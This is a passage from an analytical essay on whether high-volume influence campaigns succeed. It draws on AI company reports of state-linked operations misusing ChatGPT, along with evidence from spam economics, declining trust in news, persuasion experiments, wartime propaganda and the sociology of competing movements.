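| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

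OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), covered five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

The ratings didn't climb steadily after that. OpenAI (2025) recounts that it had put an operation called Stop News in Category 3 in October 2024, largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with other organizations. Ten months later, the main X account of one of the operation's brands had 172 followers. In June 2026, OpenAI rated two China-linked clusters Category 1. One tried to stir up opposition to American data centers, and the other dealt with tariffs and technology. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the data center campaign as seizing on existing worries about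 energy prices, without spreading meaningfully beyond its own activity.

The operators of the Burke Institute campaign promoted an "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts in Israel, whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. One article about migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. Fortune (2026) found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank.

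OpenAI put this operation at the low end of Category 3. Its posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Anyone who relied on Meta's figure of about 400 followers would have badly underestimated its audience.

In "Bogus Bylines", one of the operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), users in Iran posed as seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write emails offering them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that real outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the work looked like a company's campaign for a client.

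One article reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, under the name Ervin Hoskins. *Periódico local de Florida publicó una columna de opinión falsa* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that, according to the newspaper's editor, the article came from PeaceVoice, a small organization in Oregon that had been sending him columns for years. He found it thought-provoking and, because he knew PeaceVoice, didn't check who the author was. Since the editor relied on PeaceVoice's judgment, the operators needed to deceive only PeaceVoice.

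The same operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments about the war. These typically got fewer than 100 likes, views or replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

The Russian operation "Dark Clark" was the first that OpenAI had put in Category 5. Its operators invented a woman named Mia Clark and used her to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a Latin American think tank. They hired local researchers and directed their work. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center published more than 60 articles, many with original research. OpenAI believes the staff did not know they were working for Russians.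 By the four levels of success used here, the staff count as recruits because they worked for the campaign, although they were drawn in by wages rather than propaganda.

The operation's widest-reaching story began with a handful of emails to schools in Peru. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom some Ukrainians admire and whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and a Polish news report followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The story spread because each step gave the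 next person something real to react to.

The operators also circulated a fake recording during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, someone posing as an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government publicly denied this, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*.

Official denials show a problem with using the scale to judge defenses. A government's quick denial might stop people from believing a rumor, but it is also evidence that the rumor reached high-ranking people. A Category 5 rating therefore means that people noticed Dark Clark, and sometimes that someone responded well. It doesn't measure how many people changed their minds about Ukraine, and none of the reported incidents put anyone in office.

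### Whether volume causes failure

Doppelganger's operators ran masses of ads that hardly anyone saw, and Bogus Bylines' comments did worse than its articles. These results don't show that flooding itself is ineffective, because high-volume methods also tend to get little effort per message. The articles reached readers because real editors published them, so the comparison shows the value of a trusted distributor, not that fewer comments would have done better.

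An operation by Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network, offers a cleaner comparison because an operator got seven tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt. Six X accounts posted them. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that the tweets' views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. The accounts had between 827 and over 600,000 followers. The difference in views probably had more to do with the accounts than with the wording. Nimmo similarly told KQED in 2024 that AI can produce more content but doesn't solve the problem of distributing it.

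The record also leaves out operations that nobody caught. Suppose 1,000 campaigns run and 50 of them succeed. If investigators catch 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will report 760 failures and 5 successes. The success rate among reported campaigns will be about 0.7%, although the true rate is 5%.

The bias could also run the other way, because a successful campaign leaves news stories and official statements for investigators to find. If investigators caught 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the apparent success rate would be 30%. Nobody knows which bias is stronger. Nimmo acknowledged in 2024 that there were probably groups using AI that OpenAI didn't know about, and warned that operations can fail for years and then "suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them."

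Some campaigns last much longer than the two-week lag in the earlier example before anyone stops them. Bogus Bylines' articles appeared over about 15 months, and the Burke Institute's website was registered a year and a half before OpenAI announced its bans.

The companies are also evaluating their own defenses. Meta has a reason to say that its systems block most bad ads, and OpenAI has one to say that ChatGPT doesn't give propagandists a bigger audience. Nimmo designed the scale OpenAI uses before becoming its principal investigator, which probably makes its ratings more consistent but doesn't make them independent. But OpenAI published a Category 5 rating for an operation that used its own product, which is hard to explain as an attempt to play down the problem.

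Operators' own claims are even less reliable. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America they could take credit for even if they hadn't been involved. Bogus Bylines' operators calculated their social media impact deceptively. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued in 2024 that leaked documents from the Social Design Agency showed it similarly citing Western reports about its work as proof of effectiveness.

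Contractors' dishonesty about their results may protect the public a little. An attacker can't move money to the most promising campaigns without knowing which they are, and if every contractor reports success, the attacker may keep paying for ads that nobody sees. This dishonesty might also help explain why Doppelganger's operators kept running such ads.

An operation's internal reports can also help expose it. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about work they had done without AI. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that this shortcut had helped get them caught.

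Even if the reported success rates were accurate, the average result would be misleading because it obscures rare successes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by August 2026, some of which ran scams rather than influence operations. If, as a rough guide, one operation in 40 reaches Category 5, another 100 independent operations would have a 92% chance of producing at least one more, even though the case reports would show that almost all of them had failed.

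None of this shows whether p falls as n rises. To find out from company records, researchers would need to compare campaigns' success rates between periods when few were running and periods when many were, with defenders searching equally hard in both.

### Flooding the fact-checkers

Operators can also aim a flood at the people who are supposed to stop it. In Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, they make fake videos and images, often carrying the logos of real news organizations, then email newsrooms and fact-checkers asking them to verify the fakes. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, and Reset Tech, a nonprofit, exposed the campaign in 2024 and counted more than 800 targeted organizations. They later found that its output had grown from 230 pieces of content in a year to 587 in eight months, and that most of the 587 were made with AI tools.

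The operators can gain in two ways. If a fact-checker publishes a correction, people who would never have seen the fake learn about it, and some may remember the claim better than the correction. The requests also take up fact-checkers' time. Suppose a team can check 20 claims a day and gets 20 genuine requests. If 180 more arrive that it can't distinguish from these, it will get to only about two of the genuine requests. False claims from campaigns unrelated to Operation Overload would then go unchecked, and p would rise with volume for those campaigns.

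That is close to a worst case, because fact-checkers can learn to recognize the emails. Sending hundreds of similar messages to people who talk to one another also makes a campaign easier to detect, and CheckFirst and Reset Tech used the messages to trace this one. Fact-checkers can also refuse to publish a correction until a claim has reached a real audience. The harm probably depends on how quickly a team can set aside a fake request, which takes less work than checking it.

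### Enforcement since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and began replacing it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Meta kept its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, so the change mainly affected how it handles false posts rather than how it finds fake networks.

Meta also publishes its findings less often than it used to. The index in Meta (2024) shows monthly CIB reports for most of 2020 and 2021, then quarterly threat reports. The August 2026 report covers about half a year. Outsiders may therefore wait longer to learn what Meta has found, although removals haven't necessarily declined.

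X shares even less information. In October 2026, it announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts over suspected Chinese, Russian and Iranian operations ahead of the American midterm elections. Yang notes in *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran* that X published no evidence or breakdown by country. Nobody can tell from the number of accounts alone how many campaigns X stopped.

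The US government has cut back more sharply. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse, and the department shut its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the agency responsible for election security put on leave staff who had worked on misinformation. That August, the director of national intelligence announced plans to shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Supporters of these cuts argued that such offices had encouraged platforms to censor Americans.

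The cuts may make some operations harder to find, because government agencies can have information that no company has. OpenAI compared Dark Clark's research center to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet. Facebook found that operation after a tip from the FBI. Companies can still tip each other off, as OpenAI did with the Burke Institute, but each mainly sees what happens on its own services.

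Nobody has measured how much the cuts changed the odds of detection. In the earlier model, an attacker whose campaigns share a weakness has at most a 1 − q chance of success. If q fell from 90% to 80%, that limit would double from 10% to 20%.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate. Their assessments must consider deliberate manipulation, including through fake accounts and automation. These platforms must also pay for independent audits, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential election. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, not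 for failing to remove covert networks.

The act also gives approved researchers a right to request data from these platforms, which could help them estimate how many covert networks go undetected, the biggest gap in the record. Two teams could search the same platform without sharing their findings. If one found 40 networks, the other found 30, and 10 were on both lists, the first team would have caught a third of the second team's networks. If it also caught a third of all networks, there would be about 120 in total, and both teams would have missed 60 of them. The true total would probably be higher, since both teams would tend to find the same careless operators.

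## Long-run evidence on public attention and trust

Records of exposed influence operations go back only about a decade and omit campaigns that nobody detected. Spammers and telephone fraudsters have flooded people with cheap messages and calls for much longer, and researchers can sometimes count both how many attempts were made and how many succeeded.

### One sale for every 12 million emails

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. They ran eight of the machines that relayed the criminals' orders and changed the links in some of the emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website.

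Over 26 days, the computers that researchers were watching sent almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy. About 10,500 people visited a copy of the pharmacy's site, and 28 went on to the purchase page. The researchers counted those 28 visits as sales, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The orders would have come to $2,731.88.

The researchers estimated that they saw only about 1.5% of Storm's activity. If the rest did equally well, the whole campaign made roughly 1,900 sales during that period, or dozens a day, even though any one email was almost certain to fail. At that rate, it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

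Whether this paid depended on who owned the network. Kanich and colleagues give typical figures for advertising by post, which make a useful comparison:

| | Advertising by post | Storm's pharmacy spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a million messages | $250,000 or more | About $80 if bought from a spammer |
| Result per million messages | 21,500 responses | 0.08 sales |
| Cost per response or sale | About $12 | About $1,000 |

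A response isn't always a sale, so the table somewhat overstates how well postal mail performed. Still, spam cost a lot per sale, even though each message cost very little to send. Each million emails earned about $8, and the pharmacy probably kept half of that, so someone paying $80 per million would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves, at a cost of roughly two or three good programmers' wages.

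Most of the spam emails failed before anyone could be skeptical of them. In the study's test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. Infected computers that were added to a widely used blacklist during the study had typically been sending spam for only an hour and a half before they were listed.

It is harder to tell whether people had also become warier. The United States received much more of this spam than any other country and had the lowest response rate, as one would expect if exposure builds resistance. But Kanich and colleagues suggest that differences between countries reflect both the quality of spam filters and how much users have learned about spam, and they can't separate the two. Despite its low rate, the United States was among the three countries with the most responses.

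Their study covers less than a month, so it can't show whether total sales had fallen over the years. They mention a spammer who reportedly sold an herbal stimulant to 0.036% of ten million addresses in or before 2003, which would be 3,600 sales. Compared with that spammer, Storm sent about 2,300 times as many emails and made half as many sales. A drop in the sales rate that large would more than cancel the growth in volume. But this compares one anecdote with one botnet selling something else, and the researchers warn strongly against applying their rates elsewhere.

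Filters made mass advertising by email a poor business, but email remained unsafe as criminals also changed what they sent. In 2023 the FBI received about 21,000 complaints of business email compromise, in which someone impersonates a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Reported losses came to about $2.9 billion, or more than $130,000 per complaint.

Spam filters have also burdened honest senders. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their email and keep spam complaints low. A small charity that gets the authentication settings wrong may have its newsletters sent to spam folders, and it may not notice.

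### Who loses when nobody answers the phone

Software can't judge a phone call by its contents before someone answers, so people have protected themselves by ignoring calls from numbers they don't recognize. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they generally didn't answer their cellphone when an unknown number called. Most of those said they would check a voicemail, but 14% of all respondents said they would ignore the voicemail too.

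Telephone polling has become much harder. The response rate in Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. At those rates, completing 1,000 interviews would have taken about 2,800 households in 1997 and nearly 17,000 in 2018. In October 2022, Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* reported that only 0.4% of the calls in one of the newspaper's polls had produced an interview, or about two hours of dialing per interview.

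Pollsters can still get their 1,000 interviews, so their success rate has also fallen much further than the number of interviews they complete. Each interview now costs more, and Pew has moved most of its American polling online. Public health workers had a harder problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, because they needed to reach particular people quickly and couldn't substitute someone else if they didn't answer.

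Widespread refusal to answer calls hasn't ended phone fraud. YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software, estimates that Americans get about 50 billion automated calls a year, although that includes legitimate ones such as pharmacy reminders. In 2022 Americans reported losing several hundred million dollars to phone fraud, with a typical loss of about $1,400. Reported losses are an imperfect measure, since many victims tell no one.

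When most people stop answering the phone, they may hurt pollsters more than fraudsters, because a pollster needs answers from a cross-section of the public, while a fraudster needs only the few people who still pick up and believe the story. The same could happen if most people stopped believing political messages, since a health agency needs most people to believe it, but someone running 5,000 campaigns may need only one to work.

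Pew's response rate for telephone surveys had already dropped to 9% by 2012, before robocalls reached their recent volume. Caller ID, cellphones and ordinary telemarketing had by then made people more selective about which calls they answered, so robocalls can't explain the whole decline.

### Shorter turns at the top

A campaign that gets past the filters still has to hold people's attention. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) tracked a million users as they encountered thousands of new stories online. It found that attention to each story faded in a similar pattern, but how fast it faded depended on the medium.

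In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues examined whether public attention has come to fade faster. They used about 43 billion tweets to identify the 50 most used hashtags in the world for each hour from 2013 to 2016. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Over roughly the same period, the weekly number of tweets containing top hashtags rose from two million to four million.

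That sounds like bad news for a campaign, but shorter stays also mean more turns. Fifty places add up to 1,200 hours a day, enough for about 69 stays of 17.5 hours or 101 stays of 11.9 hours. If the number of hashtags competing for those places had doubled along with the tweets, each one's chance of a turn would have fallen by about a quarter, while the number that got a turn rose by almost half. (Nobody reports how many were competing, so this is only an illustration.)

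The winners weren't smaller, either, since peak popularity held steady. The faster turnover therefore mainly hurts campaigns that need attention for months.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar acceleration in a century of books, four decades of movie ticket sales, and several years of Google searches and Reddit comments. *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain* (2026) cites another study that found the same in five decades of American, British, German and Dutch music charts. Some of this acceleration predates social media. Wikipedia traffic and citations of scientific papers hardly sped up, so a false claim that gets into a reference work may not face the same competition for attention.

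To explain the pattern, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a model in which people imitate popular topics, get bored with them and move to newer ones. When they raised the rates at which people produce and consume content, topics in the model came and went faster but reached the same peaks. This makes rising volume a plausible cause but doesn't rule out others, such as changes to Twitter itself. In 2016, Twitter began ranking posts by predicted interest instead of showing the newest first.

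### Less trust, but more use of the least trusted sources

Surveys show declining trust, as we might expect if floods of manipulation make people warier. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 countries and territories, 37% of people trust most news most of the time. That is the lowest figure since the survey began measuring trust in 2015, after three years at 40%. In the United States, the figure is 25%.

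Other measures have moved in the same direction:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sometimes or often avoid the news | 29% (2017) | 42% |
| Very or extremely interested in news | 59% (2021) | Just under 46% |
| Worried about what is real or fake online | 58% (2025) | 62% |

In a December 2025 survey of more than 3,500 Americans, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half felt worn out by the amount of news. Six in ten had reduced how much news they followed, and two thirds had stopped using at least one source.

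An immune response should make people harder to manipulate, and it isn't clear that this is happening. Only 22% trust the news they see on social media, yet social media and video networks have become the most widely used source of news, ahead of television and news organizations' own websites. The Reuters Institute describes people as putting convenience before confidence. People who give up on newspapers but keep scrolling through social media may well see a larger proportion of manipulative material.

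Part of the fall in trust may come from people switching to less trusted news sources without becoming warier. Over five years, the share of people whose main source is social media rose from 22% to 30%. If trust is 22% for news on social media and 45% for all other news, that shift alone would lower average trust by almost two points. It can't account for all of this year's three-point drop, since it took five years.

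Politics probably explains more of the decline. The institute points to unstable governments, divisive elections and politicians' attacks on journalists in several of the countries with the largest falls. News avoidance jumped by 7 points in Denmark and 9 in Norway, and the institute says this was likely a response to real events, including the crisis over Greenland and, in Norway, scandals involving the crown princess.

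Trust in the most widely used individual news brands has held up better than trust in news overall. People may be showing discernment by still relying on outlets they know while doubting the rest. That would also make it harder for an honest new outlet to gain trust, because to a wary reader it would look much the same as one recently created by a propagandist.

### Worry that came before the fakes

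*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans in August 2023, 15 months before the presidential election. Of these, 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the election. The campaign's best-known AI incident, a set of robocalls imitating President Biden's voice, happened in New Hampshire five months after the survey.

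Yan and colleagues found that people who had used AI tools were about as worried as people who hadn't. The odds of being concerned rose by 28% for each step up a seven-step scale of how often people followed AI news. People who got AI news from television had 47% higher odds of being concerned than those who didn't, and the difference was largest among people aged 65 or older. These are correlations, so worried people may follow more news about what worries them. The researchers also didn't measure how many AI fakes anyone had seen.

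Surveys are a weak measure of people's exposure to AI-generated election content. Motyl and Gurley's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites a survey in which 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw election content they thought was AI-generated. Some of it would have been real, and they would have missed the most convincing fakes. According to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, researchers had so little data on actual use that a group at New York University built its own archive of AI political content.

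Public worry seems to track news coverage at least as well as it tracks exposure. This can be useful, since warnings help most before an attack. But worried people also reject real evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photo of a large crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). By then the public had heard months of warnings about AI fakes, which presumably made the claim easier to believe.

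### Whether mass persuasion is hard with any tool

Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* contrasts fears about the 2024 elections with the Alan Turing Institute's finding of no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that this was predictable, because persuading large numbers of people is hard whatever the tools. Voters already have party loyalties, group identities and opinions. Messages have to reach them through crowded feeds, and those that do usually change their views only a little.

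They support this with large field studies:

- A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections estimated an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero.
- In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each received an average of 754 political ads over eight months. The effects on turnout were very small.
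- Removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge or views of the candidates.

The evidence from commercial advertising is only slightly more encouraging for manipulators. A review of hundreds of estimates from 1940 to 2004 found that raising a brand's advertising budget by 1% increased its sales by about 0.1% in the short term, and that the effect shrank over the decades. Consumers may have become harder to persuade as advertising increased, but large changes in products and media could also explain the decline.

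Simon and Altay also answer the objection that repetition would eventually persuade people. They cite experiments in which repeating a claim no longer made it more believable if people distrusted the source or thought the information around them was generally poor. This is some of the better evidence for an immune response, because a flood of junk could itself create that impression. But honest organizations also rely on repetition, and it would presumably stop helping them in the same environment.

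One good reply to Simon and Altay is that, on their own evidence, a tiny average effect could change an election result. The eight-month ad campaign raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. In a state with five million eligible voters split evenly between the two groups, the same effects would move the margin by 17,500 votes, more than the roughly 11,800 by which Biden won Georgia in 2020. This calculation generously assumes that everyone would react as the persuadable voters in the study did.

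Critics can also object to the setting. American presidential candidates and their allies spend billions of dollars on voters who know the parties well, so an experiment there measures what one more campaign adds to a crowded contest. It is weak evidence about a contest in which only one side is campaigning. Brookings mentions the hypothesis that AI may matter more in smaller races, which national results wouldn't reveal.

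In experiments, newer chatbots have changed people's opinions much more than ordinary ads do. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people, but argues that the experimenters paid their participants to take part, and that in ordinary life people may avoid or discount a chatbot they distrust, as they do with politicians and newspapers. Getting people to start a conversation with a political chatbot is expensive, which supports his argument. He worries more that governments and the media will damage trust in themselves by using AI carelessly.

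He and Altay make a strong case against the idea that anyone with a good chatbot can swing a national election. Their case is much less reassuring about 5,000 attempts with different targets, because researchers would see an average effect near zero whether every campaign failed or one in a thousand succeeded.

### Disbelief after the First World War

The best-known example of a public learning to distrust propaganda began in April 1917, when British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down the bodies of its own soldiers for fat. In 1925, the British foreign secretary told Parliament that he accepted the German government's word that the story had never had any foundation.

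By the late 1920s, many people in Britain and the United States felt that their governments had tricked them during the First World War. Arthur Ponsonby, a British politician, collected examples in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928), and readers came to regard atrocity stories in general as inventions. The public had become more skeptical but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Some of the worst stories were true. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later documented that German troops killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914.

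In 1937, a group of American educators and academics founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis to teach people to recognize manipulation. It described seven common devices, including name-calling, testimonials and the "bandwagon" appeal to do what everyone else is doing. Its approach was much like modern prebunking. Critics made the familiar complaint that it taught students to be cynical about everything. The institute closed in 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War.

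That same year, reports that Germany was murdering Europe's Jews began to reach the British and American public in detail. In January 1943, Gallup asked Americans about the claim that Germans had killed two million Jews since the war began. Only 47% thought it was true, 29% called it a rumor, and the rest had no opinion. In August 1943, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised against endorsing reports of gas chambers and compared them with the old corpse story.

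His note is direct evidence that the earlier lie influenced at least one important official. Historians only partly support the broader causal claim. Walter Laqueur and Deborah Lipstadt, who studied how news of the Holocaust spread, both treat memories of First World War propaganda as one of several reasons for the disbelief. The crime was also unprecedented in scale. Newspapers often put the reports on inside pages, many readers were antisemitic, and in 1941 Britain's Ministry of Information had told its staff to use atrocity stories sparingly and not to focus on Jews. People who do not want to act on a report may also cite an old hoax as an excuse to dismiss it.

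The doubt faded as evidence accumulated. By late 1944, when most of the victims were already dead, about three quarters of Americans believed that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps, although most of them greatly underestimated how many.

The disillusion also didn't protect everyone from later propaganda. Hitler admired Britain's wartime campaigns and wrote in *Mein Kampf* about what Germany should learn from them. This case can't show what a flood of separate campaigns would do, because a few governments produced most of the propaganda, and the exposure of famous lies seems to have mattered more than the number of messages.

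### Separating volume from everything else

Between 1997 and 2026, the number of messages people received grew enormously, as did the number of devices, channels and feeds, and politics in many countries became more hostile. Any of these changes, or several reinforcing one another, could have caused a fall in trust or response rates over those years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the same difficulty with generative AI, whose effects are hard to trace because people are adding it to processes that were already complex.

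Longer data series wouldn't separate the effects of message volume from those of other changes, because those changes would continue too. A sudden change in volume would be more informative. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several of the largest spam networks. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight and took months to recover. People's phones, politics and email habits barely changed that week.

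If researchers had been measuring purchases per delivered email at the time, they could have checked whether the remaining spammers did better after most of their competitors had gone. An improvement within days would have suggested crowding, while a slow one would have suggested that people were becoming less wary. Social media companies could make the same comparison whenever they remove a very large network, by tracking how many people respond to manipulative accounts that were already active during the removal but were found later.

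## Histories of rival movements seeking the same followers and offices

The spammers who survived the McColo shutdown lost most of their competitors overnight. Political and religious movements seldom provide such a clean test of the effects of competition, but sociologists have followed whole populations of them for decades and can check whether groups do worse when they have more rivals.

### Familiarity first, crowding later

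Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology, studies organizations of one kind much as biologists study a species. Its best-known theory, *density dependence*, holds that an organization's prospects depend on how many others like it exist.

When a country's first labor union is founded, workers don't know what a union is and nobody has experience running one. Each new union makes the idea more familiar and trains more organizers, but the hundredth adds much less familiarity than the second did. Competition, in contrast, increases more with each added union. *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) ties competition to the number of possible pairs of rivals, which is 45 for 10 organizations and 4,950 for 100. As a kind of organization becomes more common, its failure rate should therefore fall and then rise, while its founding rate should rise and then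 fall.

Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, found the predicted curve in the founding of American national unions from 1836 to 1985. Van der Linden (1990), in *Labour History and Organizational Ecology*, reports that their later study of failures traced 479 unions and found that the failure rate first fell and then rose as the number of unions grew. Wars, immigration and strike waves had no detectable effect on that rate.

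Carroll, who developed the theory with Hannan and so isn't a neutral judge, writes that most tests on other populations support it, and that the exceptions usually come from studies that miss a population's early years. Critics object that researchers infer familiarity from the curve without measuring it. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, offers some separate support. It distinguished the age of each commune from the age of its design, and found strong evidence that designs gain legitimacy as they age.

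If influence campaigns behave like this, early ones could raise p for later ones. Ecologists often fit their data with the exponential of a quadratic. Suppose success per attempt followed a curve of that shape, with made-up coefficients:

p(n) = 1% · exp(0.02n − 0.0001n²)

| Campaigns (n) | Success per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
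| 100 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 94% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 0.15 | 14% |

Going from 100 campaigns to 200 cuts each campaign's odds by almost two thirds but barely lowers the attacker's chance. Increasing the number to 300 reduces that chance to almost zero. Real populations may seldom reach the last row of the table, because founders notice the crowding and stop founding.

Survival is also a poor measure of success. Hannan and Freeman point out that the number of American unions leveled off about 40 years before union membership began to grow explosively. A count of unions would have missed the biggest change in their power. Small organizations can also succeed, as did one union of skilled currency and stock certificate printers that never had more than 300 members but organized everyone in its trade.

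Carroll describes a later stage that the basic theory can't explain. The number of American carmakers fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945, whereas simulations of the theory level off at the peak. This may be partly because organizations founded in crowded times stay more likely to fail for as long as they exist. Many campaigns launched at once might be similarly fragile, even after most of their rivals had gone. But the remaining carmakers included General Motors and Ford, which were far more powerful than any of the 350 had been in 1910.

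### Protest groups that compete and still help the cause

*Interorganizational Influences on the Founding of African American Organizations, 1955-1985* (Minkoff, 1995) examines 214 national organizations. The founding rate of advocacy groups, which try to change policy by conventional means, rose with the number of service groups, such as the National Urban League, until there were about 28 service groups. Each additional advocacy group was associated with a roughly 6% lower founding rate for further advocacy groups. Organizations seem to have helped those of a different kind and hindered those similar to themselves. These estimates are fragile because they rest on only 31 yearly observations.

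Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, studied how crowding affected the movement as a whole, using data on 292 Black organizations from 1955 to 1988. New groups broadened the movement's range of goals until there were about 127 groups, and its range of tactics until there were about 108. Each range narrowed beyond that point. But the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights tended to be higher after years with more groups, even when they controlled for the diversity of goals and tactics.

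So rivalry might hurt many groups without hurting their shared cause. The correlation doesn't prove that the groups caused the higher budgets, since a more sympathetic public could have encouraged both. An attacker whose 5,000 campaigns serve one aim wouldn't mind if most of them closed, provided the aim advanced.

Groups can also respond to crowding by specializing. In *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, King and Soule (2008) found that more competition led groups in the peace, women's and environmental movements to adopt narrower goals and tactics. Specialists were less likely to survive, except in movements that a few organizations dominated. This fits Carroll's account of American brewing, where the number of brewers fell to 43 in 1983, then passed 400 by 1995 as small specialists appeared alongside the large brewers.

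According to AcaWiki's page on *Competition and resource partitioning in three social movement industries*, King and Soule identified groups from protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1986, and kept only those active in New York State. Their sample would not include a group that only lobbied an official in private.

Specialized groups don't always compete. Levitsky (2007), in *Niche Activism*, describes how activists fit very different organizations into one movement identity. A movement's acceptance can also eventually keep newcomers out. Archibald (2008) found that growing social and political acceptance at first helped people found self-help organizations but later discouraged it, because the established groups had fixed what such an organization was supposed to be.

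### Many new religions, few converts

In the 1970s, a student in London or San Francisco could meet recruiters from the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement, the Children of God, the Divine Light Mission and Scientology. All of them wanted young people with time to spare. Many parents believed these groups used brainwashing methods that hardly anyone could resist.

In *The making of a moonie*, Barker (1984) examined that belief for the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. Of 1,000 people the church persuaded to attend an overnight program in 1979, 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

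Critics of the church thought 4% was alarmingly high. They compared it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their families and jobs, whereas many Moonies left theirs to work for the church. At 4%, a church that brings in 100 guests has a 98% chance of keeping at least one. Barker's numbers are good evidence against irresistible brainwashing, but they don't show that recruiting was futile.

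In the early 1970s, parents in California organized to get their children out of the Children of God, and "deprogrammers" began seizing members and arguing with them until they renounced their group. In November 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the settlement of an American religious group in Guyana, and fear of cults spread far beyond the affected families. Groups of worried parents later combined into a national organization, the Cult Awareness Network.

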